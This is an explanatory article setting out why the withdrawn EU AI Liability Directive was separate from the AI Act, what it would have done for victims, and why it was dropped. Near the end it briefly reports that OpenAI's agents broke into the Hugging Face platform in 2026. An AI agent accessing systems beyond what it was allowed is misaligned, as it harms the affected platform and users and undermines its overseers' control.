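# The misconception that the EU AI Liability Directive is part of the AI Act

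## Two separate texts: the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive was a proposal for a European Union law to help people harmed by artificial intelligence win compensation in court. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 28 September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025, so it never became law. It was never a chapter, an annex or an amendment of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024.

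The two texts are connected. In the memorandum that opens its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission presented the proposal as part of a package with the AI Act and a revision of the EU's product safety rules, and called safety and liability "two sides of the same coin". The Commission reasoned that safety rules make accidents rarer but don't eliminate them, and that liability rules apply once damage has happened. But each text in the package needs its own vote, so one can pass while another fails.

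### Proposals, laws and kinds of liability

An EU law of this type begins as a Commission proposal and binds nobody until both the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, have adopted it. Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the signed text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive before either institution had adopted it.

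The AI Act is a regulation, an EU law that applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that each member state must then write into its own law, a step called transposition. A directive made sense for compensation claims because they depend mostly on national law, which differs widely between member states. The European Commission meant to keep national conditions such as fault and causation and to change only how victims prove them. Even if the AI Liability Directive had been adopted, it would therefore have applied to companies through 27 national laws.

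The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links* (2024), which compares the AI Act with the EU's liability texts, gives the hypothetical example of a street-cleaning robot that hits a baby stroller and hurts the child. The accident could have two kinds of legal consequence.

One is public enforcement, in which an authority investigates whether the companies behind the robot followed the safety rules and can fine them or take the robot off the market. The child's family is not a party to this and receives nothing from it.

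The other is civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for damage. The parents sue in a national court themselves and receive the money if they win. Under fault-based liability, they must show that the defendant, perhaps the company operating the robot, caused the injury by acting wrongly, whether on purpose or by negligence. Strict liability does not depend on fault. Under the Product Liability Directive, a separate law that imposes strict liability for defective products, the parents would have to show that the robot was defective, and the manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that its staff had been careful.

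The AI Liability Directive concerned fault-based claims. Its full title refers to "non-contractual" liability, meaning liability between parties who have no contract with each other. The directive would have eased the victim's burden of proof through court-ordered disclosure of evidence and certain presumptions. According to the European Commission, it "does not create a new claim to compensation".

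### The two texts side by side

| | AI Act | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Type of act | Regulation | Directive |
| Commission proposal | COM(2021) 206, April 2021 | COM(2022) 496, 28 September 2022 |
| Procedure number | 2021/0106(COD) | 2022/0303(COD) |
| Subject | Safety and transparency duties for those who develop, sell or use AI | Proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI |
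| Who enforces it | National market surveillance authorities, and the Commission through its AI Office | National courts, when a victim sues (had it become law) |
| What a breach leads to | Corrective orders, removal from the market, fines | Compensation, if the victim's claim succeeds under national law |
| Who receives the money | Public budgets | The victim |
| Status in December 2026 | In force as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, amended in July 2026 | Withdrawn in October 2025, never law |

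The quickest way to check that the two texts are separate is to compare their procedure numbers. Parliament and the Council track each proposal under its own number, and a part of the AI Act would not have had one. The timing also indicates that they are separate. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, discussions on the directive stopped until the AI Act had passed and then resumed in 2024, which could hardly have happened if the directive were part of the Act.

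The AI Act applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's heaviest demands. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The amendment did not add the directive's rules to the Act.

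### What the AI Act provides on damage

Harm to people is one of the reasons for the AI Act, which addresses it in several places, including recital 9. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain its purpose and guide courts in reading it, but do not create rights by themselves. Under recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the existing rights of people affected by AI systems "remain unaffected and fully applicable". These rights expressly include compensation under the 1985 directive on defective products, the forerunner of the Product Liability Directive. The recital does not mention the AI Liability Directive, although that proposal had been public for well over a year when lawmakers settled the final wording.

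As Recital 9 also states, lawmakers wanted the Act to make existing remedies more effective by requiring companies to document their AI systems and keep records. These records could decide a lawsuit, but the Act's articles open them to authorities rather than to claimants. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, get full access to the documentation and training data of a high-risk system, and Article 78 binds them to confidentiality. Under Article 73, the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under their own name, must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The article doesn't require the provider to inform or compensate the injured person.

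Two provisions on testing in the AI Act address liability directly. One is Article 57, which covers regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new AI systems under an authority's supervision. Participants "remain liable under applicable Union and national liability law" for damage to third parties, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* page. The same paragraph protects a company from fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A company that meets these conditions can still owe compensation to anyone its experiment injures.

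Article 60 likewise makes the provider liable under other EU and national law for tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The European Parliament and Council kept that rule in the Digital Omnibus and extended it. A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and trains if their national frameworks ensure compliance with the liability paragraph of Article 60. In both articles, lawmakers assumed that other laws determined who pays for damage.

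#### Complaints and explanations

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2022) wrote that the AI Act "does not contain any individual rights of affected persons", and that the liability proposals lacked substantive rules on how to develop and use AI. His remark still circulates. It was a fair description of the Commission's draft, but it no longer fits the Act, because the final text gives individuals a right to complain and a right to an explanation.

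The right to complain is in Article 85, which EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties* page reproduces from the amended text. Any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. Complainants need not have suffered harm themselves, and they cannot obtain damages this way. Lawmakers explained in the passage on the European Commission's *Recital 170* page that they went no further because EU and national law, in their view, "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI harms. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems of large technology companies, now takes complaints through an online form. The Commission's instructions exclude infringements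 of other EU laws and of national laws, so the form cannot be used to claim compensation under national law.

Article 86 is more useful to someone preparing a lawsuit. It applies when a deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally, bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role. For example, a rejected job applicant could learn that software had ranked the applications. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, summarises the exceptions, which include systems that help run critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and cases in which EU or national law restricts the right.

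The European Commission described this right as strengthening the position of people who already have a claim to compensation under other law, for example after discrimination in hiring or lending. An explanation may give such a person their first piece of evidence, but it does not create the claim. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 86, but it postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify a listed system as high-risk, and it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then.

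#### Fines

Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for engaging in a prohibited practice. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. Article 101 allows fines on providers of general-purpose AI models of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

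Damage can affect the size of a fine. The factors listed in Article 99 include the number of people affected, "the level of damage suffered by them" and anything the company did to mitigate the harm. A company that injures many people may well pay more, and one that compensates them promptly may pay less. But the fine itself goes to public funds, and no article reserves a share for victims. Under the Digital Omnibus, fines that the AI Office imposes for AI systems under its supervision go to the EU's general budget.

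The AI Act's newest prohibition illustrates the separation. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that markets such a system faces the highest tier of fines, but the person depicted receives none of that money. Lawmakers noted in recital 16 of the amendment that the ban does not affect the remedies national law offers individuals to protect their image, privacy and dignity. The person depicted would have to sue under those laws.

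#### The nearest thing to a claim

Article 110 is the provision of the AI Act that comes closest to private compensation. It adds the Act to the list of laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, under which consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many consumers at once. They can ask a court to stop an infringement and can also seek redress, including compensation. Article 110 does not itself create a right to damages for breach of the AI Act, because the representative actions directive is procedural. It governs who may bring a case and how, while the consumers' entitlement to money has to come from another rule of EU or national law.

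The AI Act creates no claim to compensation of its own. By contrast, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives anyone who suffers damage from a breach of that regulation a right to compensation from the organisation responsible.

A breach of the Act can still matter in a compensation case, because a national court may treat it as evidence that the company was at fault. National law determines how much weight the breach carries and how the victim must prove that it caused the damage. The Commission wanted the AI Liability Directive to address these questions.

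## How the directive would have helped victims prove their case

Victims who sue under fault-based rules must prove fault, damage and the causal link between the two. The European Commission said the opacity, autonomy and complexity of some AI systems can make that link hard to prove. It thought victims would find it especially hard to show that a particular input, for which the defendant was responsible, had caused the system to produce a particular harmful output. Victims may not know whom to sue, because many people and companies can help design, supply and run one system. The Commission feared that high up-front costs would deter some victims from claiming.

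The directive would have made such claims easier to prove, including claims about hiring software. In its 2024 analysis, the European Commission gave the example of an employer that screens CVs with an AI system and ignores the instructions on the quality of the data about applicants. To extend that example, suppose the employer feeds in such poor scans that the software misses one applicant's degree and automatically rejects her. She sues for the salary she has lost, but at the start her only evidence is the rejection email.

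### Which claims the directive covered

Article 1 limited the directive to non-contractual, fault-based claims for damage that an AI system caused after the deadline for transposition. Within those limits, companies as well as individuals could claim against anyone at fault, including a hacker, for any damage that national law compensated. Under Article 2, heirs, insurers that had taken over the victim's rights and people acting on behalf of several victims could also claim. Article 6 would have added the directive to the list of laws on which consumer organisations can base representative actions.

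National law would still have decided many cases. Li and Schütte point out in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that in France a contract between the parties rules out a claim under tort law, the law on liability outside contracts. A French customer suing the company that sold them an AI system might therefore have gained nothing from the directive, while a German customer could have chosen between the two kinds of claim. The job applicant has no employment contract, so this rule probably wouldn't affect her. But she has lost only money, and tort law often limits compensation for purely financial losses. Her claim would be stronger if the bad data had led to discrimination, because victims of discrimination typically have a right to compensation, as the European Commission noted.

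A larger obstacle was that Recital 15 excluded damage that follows from a human decision when the AI system has only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that in such cases a victim can trace the damage to a human act, as in any other lawsuit. So the directive would not have helped the applicant if a recruiter had rejected her after looking at the software's score.

In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2023) wanted the restriction deleted. He warned that companies could have staff rubber-stamp the machine's output, and that people who check such output may trust it too readily. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an employer that followed the Act could have fallen outside the directive by doing so. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them. Judges might have read this one narrowly, but victims could not have counted on that.

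### Getting hold of the evidence

Article 3 of the directive could have given victims access to documentation and logs that they cannot see under the AI Act. National courts could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose relevant evidence about a specific high-risk system suspected of causing damage, such as the employer's screening software.

The applicant could have used Article 3 before suing. She would first have had to ask the employer for the evidence and be refused. Then she would have had to give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps her CV, the job advertisement and the rejection email. She might have asked for the scanned file, the instructions for the software and the log of her assessment.

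The court could have ordered disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, such as the relevant parts of a data set. It would have had to consider trade secrets and could have restricted who saw the documents or attended the hearings. Once she had sued, it could also have ordered the employer to preserve evidence. If the software's provider held the log, the court could have ordered the provider to disclose it, but only after she had made "all proportionate attempts" to obtain the evidence from the employer.

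If an employer had disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty to follow the instructions on data quality, which is what the evidence was meant to prove. This presumption would have been rebuttable, meaning that the employer could still have disproved it. Merely turning down the applicant's first request would not have triggered the presumption.

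The presumption would not have applied to companies outside the lawsuit, or to anyone before a lawsuit began. Li and Schütte conclude that such companies would have had no incentive to cooperate and that the claimant could not have overcome a refusal. This slightly overstates the problem, because recital 21 was based on the assumption that national courts could enforce their orders by other means, though with delay and expense. The plausibility test is a more basic problem, since a victim may need evidence from inside the company to qualify for a disclosure order. Hacker proposed that proof of damage and of an AI system's involvement should be enough for an order, unless the claimant was a competitor who might be seeking trade secrets.

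In *Proposed AI Liability Directive*, Varošanec and Vellinga (2023) worried that a wealthy company might ignore the disclosure order, accept the presumption against it and pay compensation to keep its trade secrets. The victim would still have been compensated, as the directive intended, but the fault in the system would have stayed hidden and the company would have had less reason to repair it.

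### Linking the fault to the output

Article 4 dealt with causation. In the applicant's case, the employer's bad scans must have led to the software's rejection, and the rejection must have led to her loss of salary. The directive would have helped only with the link between the scans and the rejection. Under Article 4(1), a court had to presume such a link between fault and output if three conditions were met:

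- The defendant had breached a duty of care, under EU or national law, "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The claimant had to prove the breach unless the court already presumed it under Article 3.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The same rule would also have covered a system that failed to produce an output when it should have, such as a warning. Not every breach would have been enough. The European Commission contrasted a company running a system outside its permitted area of operation, which may well change what the system does, with one failing to file documents with an authority, which does not.

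The applicant has a good case on the first two points. Instructions on data quality exist at least partly to prevent wrong assessments, and a scan that leaves out her degree is likely to affect the result. If she also proved her loss, the court would presume that the bad scan had led to the rejection, and she would not have to explain how the software weighs qualifications.

Proving the loss is harder. To show that the rejection cost her the salary, she must show that she would probably have got the job. If two hundred people applied for one post, she may well fail, unless national law allows compensation for a lost chance. Hacker expected this part of the proof to be the easiest for most victims, because the damage affects them directly. That is plausible when an AI system has frozen someone's bank account, but less so when someone has missed out on a job.

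She could also have lost on fault. As Li and Schütte explain, a breach of duty would have been enough to trigger the presumption of causation, but national law would still have decided whether the employer was at fault. Some member states also require a subjective element, such as personal blame, so she could have obtained the presumption there and still lost the case.

### Special rules and ways out

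A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system would have had to prove a breach of one of five duties taken from the AI Act. Hacker gives the example of a bank whose facial recognition software mistakes a customer for a robber. The bank automatically freezes her accounts, and she misses payments and loses her home. Only 25% of the images used to train the software show women. If the customer proved that the training data fell short of the Act's standards, the court would presume that this had led to the mistake, so she would not have to show that software trained on balanced data would have recognised her. But she would probably need to pay an expert to examine the data, and Hacker thought such costs would keep many victims from using the directive.

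Article 4(3) named two kinds of breach by deployers of high-risk systems. One was failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, or to suspend it when necessary. The other was feeding it data that was not relevant to its purpose. The applicant would do better to rely on the instructions, because a badly scanned CV is still relevant to hiring. Unlike the list for providers, this one was not exhaustive, so breaches of other duties under EU or national law could also count.

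The employer would have had two ways to defeat the presumption. Under Article 4(4), it could show that the applicant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself, for instance because the log recorded that the software had found no degree. The European Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. Under Article 4(7), the employer could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the same software also rejected a clean copy of her CV.

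Victims of systems that are not high-risk would have had less help. They could not have used Article 3, and under Article 4(5) the court would have presumed the causal link only if it found the link excessively difficult for them to prove. The European Commission gave the example of software that sets car insurance prices and discriminates because its provider trained it on irrelevant data.

Private users would have had more protection as defendants. Under Article 4(6), the presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Someone who put a robotic lawnmower on a gravel path, where it threw a stone at a passer-by, might have faced the presumption, but not someone who only switched it on as intended.

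Hacker also found a flaw in the wording of Article 4. The presumption linked the defendant's fault to the AI system's output, but some faults occur only after the output exists. An employer that failed to check the software's rejections could argue that the software would have rejected the applicant anyway. Hacker wanted courts to presume in such cases that the lack of oversight had caused the damage. An employer that had ignored bad scans for months would have had a weaker argument, since proper monitoring might have revealed the problem before she applied.

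### What the directive borrowed from the AI Act

Several parts of the directive depended on the AI Act. Article 2 took its definitions of AI system, high-risk AI system, provider and user from the Act. Article 3 applied only to systems that the Act classified as high-risk, and Article 4 used breaches of the Act as evidence of fault. The Act did not depend on the directive, because authorities could enforce the same duties whether or not victims could rely on them in court.

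When the Commission published the directive in 2022, the AI Act was still a draft, so the references to it were in square brackets. By the time lawmakers finished the Act, many of these references were out of date. The European Commission's *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024), which its staff sent to member states that July, replaced "user" with "deployer" and corrected most of the numbers in the references.

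| Breach listed in Article 4 | AI Act article cited in 2022 | AI Act article cited in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider: training data below the quality criteria | 10(2) to (4) | 10(2) to (4) |
| Provider: insufficient transparency | 13 | 13 |
| Provider: design that prevents effective human oversight | 14 | 14 |
| Provider: insufficient accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity | 15 and 16(a) | 15 and 16(a) |
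| Provider: failure to correct, withdraw or recall the system at once | 16(g) and 21 | 16(j) and 20(1) |
| Deployer: use against the instructions | 29 | 26(1) |
| Deployer: unsuitable input data | 29(3) | 26(4) |
| Deployer: failure to monitor or suspend the system | 29 | 26(5) |

The update also changed some of the content, requiring deployers' input data to be "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant and making failure to monitor a separate item. Two recitals still cited Article 29 for deployers' duties, which had moved to Article 26. If the directive had been part of the AI Act, lawmakers would have settled its references while negotiating the Act.

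A companion paper, the European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024), considered whether Article 4 should list duties that lawmakers had added to the Act during negotiations, including training staff to understand AI, assigning competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and assessing effects on fundamental rights. The test for each was whether the duty was directly intended to protect against the victim's damage. The paper noted that well-trained staff could stop a system before it did harm, but described the duties for developers of general-purpose models as protecting society rather than individuals. It took no position on whether to amend the directive.

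The same paper considered whether the AI Act's right to an explanation mattered for Article 3. An explanation does not cover the data the system received about the person or how it processed that data. The rejected applicant would still have needed a disclosure order to find out that the software had missed her degree.

### Was the design too weak?

The European Commission chose this design after comparing three options in its impact assessment. The first was only to ease the burden of proof. The second was also to introduce strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, together with compulsory insurance. The Commission preferred the third, which was to ease the burden of proof at once and reconsider strict liability later.

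The Commission consulted the public between October 2021 and January 2022 and received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. Businesses, especially smaller ones, were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, but they warned against shifting it entirely to defendants. The Commission called rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool" for helping victims. It rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof because greater liability risks might discourage companies from developing and using AI.

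The Commission also expected economic benefits. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. A study for the Commission estimated that harmonising liability rules for AI would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. The Commission put the gain at €500 million to €1.1 billion in additional AI market value in 2025. Nobody can check these forecasts because the directive never applied.

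They also rested largely on the assumption that the directive would make national rules less fragmented, which its critics doubted. Member states could have kept rules more favourable to victims, and their own concepts of fault, damage and causation. Li and Schütte called the proposal "a liability framework in the name only" and expected years of uncertainty while the EU's Court of Justice interpreted its vaguer terms. Hacker called it "half-hearted", although he considered the presumptions a step in the right direction. He wanted a single regulation to replace both this directive and the revised product liability rules, but admitted that most member states were too attached to their own liability laws to accept one.

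The Commission could reply that it deliberately left national concepts alone so that the new rules would fit into 27 legal systems. It would then have an answer to the charge of carelessness, but it would also be conceding that victims in different countries would have had unequal chances of proving their case.

Hacker proposed strict liability only for high-risk systems that should never cause harm, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. For systems that inevitably disadvantage some people by ranking and rejecting them, he proposed broader presumptions of fault and causation. A job applicant rejected by such a system would still have had a fault-based claim, but the employer would have had to disprove its fault from the start.

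The Commission left open the possibility of strict liability. It argued in 2022 that AI products capable of endangering the general public were not yet widely available, and Article 5 would have required it to review whether strict liability and insurance were needed. Article 7 would have given member states two years to write the directive into national law, and the review would have been due five years after that. Any resulting proposal for strict liability might therefore have come about seven years after the directive took effect.

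## How the proposal was withdrawn, and the calls to bring it back

Neither the full Parliament nor the Council voted on the AI Liability Directive. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, approved the withdrawal in July and published it in October.

Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs led work on the directive. Its rapporteur, the member who steers a text through Parliament, was Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party. Voss had wanted to go further than the Commission's proposal. In 2020, Parliament had adopted his resolution calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's page on the directive. But when lawmakers returned to the directive in 2024, after the pause for the AI Act, it had little support.

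### Doubts in 2024

Voss's committee had asked Parliament's research service for a second impact assessment, which appeared on 19 September 2024. The law firm Linklaters explains in *Tackling AI liability* that the researchers criticised the Commission for analysing the policy options insufficiently. They wanted the directive to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and they discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. They also recommended turning the directive into a regulation on liability for software in general, to prevent market fragmentation. These changes would have greatly expanded a modest proposal that several governments already doubted they needed.

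Fourteen governments sent comments that autumn in reply to questions from Hungary, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 17 October, contains their answers. Belgium found the system "too complicated for victims, relative to the benefits that they might derive". It repeated Hacker's warning about staff who approve a machine's output without checking it, and thought AI-specific rules within the Product Liability Directive would have been more efficient.

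Czechia said it was hard to judge whether the rules were necessary because nobody had experience of such cases. It also feared that new fault-based rules would overshadow the strict liability regimes in Czech law, which are better for victims. Denmark wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems and advised against anything stronger than a rebuttable presumption. It cited the research service's study as a reason for caution, because a law covering all software could push suppliers of harmless products to pay for safeguards meant for dangerous ones.

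The same changes would not have satisfied all these governments. Belgium wanted more help for victims, Denmark wanted a narrower law, and Czechia was not sure it wanted a law at all. But criticism is a normal part of negotiating. France sent about twenty pages of comments and proposed wording, which suggests that it expected the talks to continue.

On 28 January 2025 the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, which was preparing an opinion for Voss's committee, first debated the directive. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the opinion, said he rejected the text. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called it "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic" and said that existing law covered every known case. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive.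 Voss also defended it as a way to bring 27 national liability laws closer together, but said he would consider dropping it if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states.

Voss nevertheless planned to publish a draft report on 4 June 2025, followed by a committee vote in January 2026 and a vote of the full Parliament in February. Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, also wanted to continue.

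### The announcement of February 2025

The Commission seems to have decided late to withdraw the directive. The European Commission's *Draft EC work programme annexes Feb 2025* (2025), a leaked draft of the annexes to its 2025 work programme, still listed the directive as a pending proposal. The final version of 11 February, the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), lists it in Annex IV instead, among the planned withdrawals. A proposal to abolish seasonal clock changes moved the other way, from the planned withdrawals to the pending proposals.

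The Commission's reason in Annex IV was "no foreseeable agreement". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission added that it would assess whether to put forward another proposal or take another type of approach. This is a stock phrase, so it doesn't show that a replacement was on its way. The Commission also used it in the leaked draft when listing an unrelated 2015 proposal on the euro area's representation at the International Monetary Fund.

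By listing the proposal, the Commission only announced that it intended to withdraw it, and a footnote in the draft gave it six months to do so. Many people mistook the listing for the withdrawal itself. Table.Media's *Work program 2025 Commission withdraws AI liability* (2025) described a "surprise move" in which the Commission had withdrawn 37 proposals. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, called the list an invitation to debate. As Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, he said Parliament and the Council could still persuade the Commission to keep a proposal if they committed to extensive work on it over the next year.

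On 18 February, Parliament's internal market committee voted to keep working on AI liability. But Andreas Schwab, from the same party as Voss, wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and look at liability again in two years, according to Kroet's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*. In April, Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wrote to the Commission to ask for an updated directive. They suggested including it in the digital simplification package planned for the end of the year, Agence Europe reported.

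In an opinion of May 2025, the internal market committee called a directive on AI liability premature and unnecessary at this stage, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose that Parliament reject it. The opinion did not bind the legal affairs committee, but it made it much harder to argue that Parliament was ready to do the work Šefčovič had asked for.

### How the Commission withdraws a proposal

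The EU treaties do not expressly give the Commission the power to withdraw proposals. Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides only that the Commission may "alter" a proposal until the Council has acted. The Commission has long argued that it can also withdraw a proposal because it alone decides whether to make one. Poptcheva (2015), in *The European Commission’s right to withdraw a legislative proposal*, describes how the EU's Court of Justice settled the question.

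The case, C-409/13, concerned emergency financial aid to countries outside the EU. The Commission had proposed a faster procedure that would let it take the decisions itself. Parliament and the Council agreed to keep the slow procedure, and in May 2013 the Commission withdrew the proposal because their changes would have defeated its purpose. The Council challenged the withdrawal in court and lost.

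In *Council v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal as long as the Council has not acted. The Commission must give Parliament and the Council its reasons, because the power to withdraw is not a veto. If either institution challenges the withdrawal, the Commission must support those reasons with "cogent evidence or arguments". Either institution can ask the Court to annul the decision.

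The AI Liability Directive clearly met the first condition, because the Council had held only preliminary discussions in a working party and had adopted no position. The reason for withdrawal was different from the one in 2013, when the lawmakers had agreed on something that the Commission could not accept. In 2025 the lawmakers had reached no agreement, and the Commission predicted that they would not reach one.

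The Council would have struggled to object to that reason, because in the earlier case it had named lack of progress as a legitimate ground for withdrawal. Parliament had a better argument, because its rapporteur had a timetable and the Commission declared the deadlock a year before the planned vote. Still, in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone expected the Court to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately.

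The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October as notice C/2025/5423. The notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), lists the directive as COM(2022) 496 and refers to the February annex for the reasons. Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025) puts the total at 32, five fewer than Table.Media had counted in February, so being on the February list did not make withdrawal certain.

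After the Commission withdrew the proposal, Parliament and the Council could not pass it themselves, because they can normally legislate only on a Commission proposal.

The remaining option was to challenge the withdrawal in court. On 3 December 2025 the legal affairs committee voted against doing so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The treaty allows only about two months from publication to bring such an action, so in practice the vote made the withdrawal final.

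### Why the Commission gave up

Good evidence supports the official explanation that governments were deadlocked. More than two years after the proposal, the Council was still holding preliminary discussions, and the comments from autumn 2024 show no common direction. In January 2025, MLex's *Timeline of EU's AI Liability Directive takes shape* described the file as "languishing in the Council".

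But the Commission must have had some reason besides deadlock for dropping this proposal, because it kept others that had also stalled. The final annexes still listed as pending a 2004 proposal on trade with northern Cyprus and a 2013 proposal for a tax on financial transactions. The AI Liability Directive was much newer, and lawmakers had deliberately paused work on it for the AI Act.

The most likely reason for the withdrawal is the drive to simplify EU law. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said at an AI summit in Paris that February that "we have to cut red tape". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, linked the decision to competitiveness and less bureaucracy, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*. A LexisNexis summary attributes the directive's "eleventh hour" appearance on the list to pressure from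 Virkkunen. The late change between the draft and the final annexes is consistent with that account, but it does not show who asked for the change.

Virkkunen gave a different argument to the legal affairs committee on 9 April 2025. She said that a directive would not have produced uniform rules across the EU, according to *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (Kroet, 2025). Critics such as Hacker had made the same point, but they wanted a regulation instead. It is a good argument for replacing the directive but a weak one for having no AI liability law, since that leaves all 27 national laws as they were.

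Voss blamed lobbying, telling IAPP that large technology companies were "terrified" of being held accountable and that the Commission had given in to them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, publicly welcomed the decision, and others in the sector had argued that the Product Liability Directive already covered the problem. Companies got what they wanted, but that does not show that they caused the decision.

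The most contested explanation is pressure from the United States. Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, the same day the Commission adopted its work programme. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* commented on how the timing looked, as the Commission presented the programme to Parliament the day after the speech. Virkkunen denied that the US government had influenced the decision in an interview with the Financial Times, summarised by Gülen (2025).

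Her denial does not settle much. As Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* points out, admitting that it had given in to US pressure would damage the EU's credibility, so she had reason to deny it either way. The timing is also inconclusive. Vance's speech, given on the day of the decision, probably came too late to cause it, though US officials could have made the same demands earlier in private. Złotowski and Hahn had called for an end to the directive two weeks before the speech, for reasons of their own. Frattone concluded that US opposition may have played a part but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

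The directive was probably easy to drop because few governments were committed to it, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a reason to do so in February 2025 rather than wait for Voss's report. US pressure may have contributed, but the main evidence for that is the timing.

### The calls for a new law in 2026

Interest in liability returned in 2026 because of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, that summer. In August the Commission began asking AI developers how they were complying with the AI Act, and it looked into incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies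 as soon as that month.

In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, describes how Voss, Benifei and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak used the incidents to argue that the law has gaps. At a summit in Dublin that October, Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

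Members of Parliament also asked the Commission to revive the directive in written question E-10-2026-003743. The Commission defended its decision before the full Parliament on 22 October 2026, in a debate officially about the global governance of AI. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes Commissioner Jozef Síkela as saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. His account matches the official reason given in February 2025 but omits simplification, which Virkkunen had stressed at the time.

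The parties that support von der Leyen's Commission disagreed in the debate. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to propose the directive again. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger, which has to pay for the damage if the charger explodes in someone's house.

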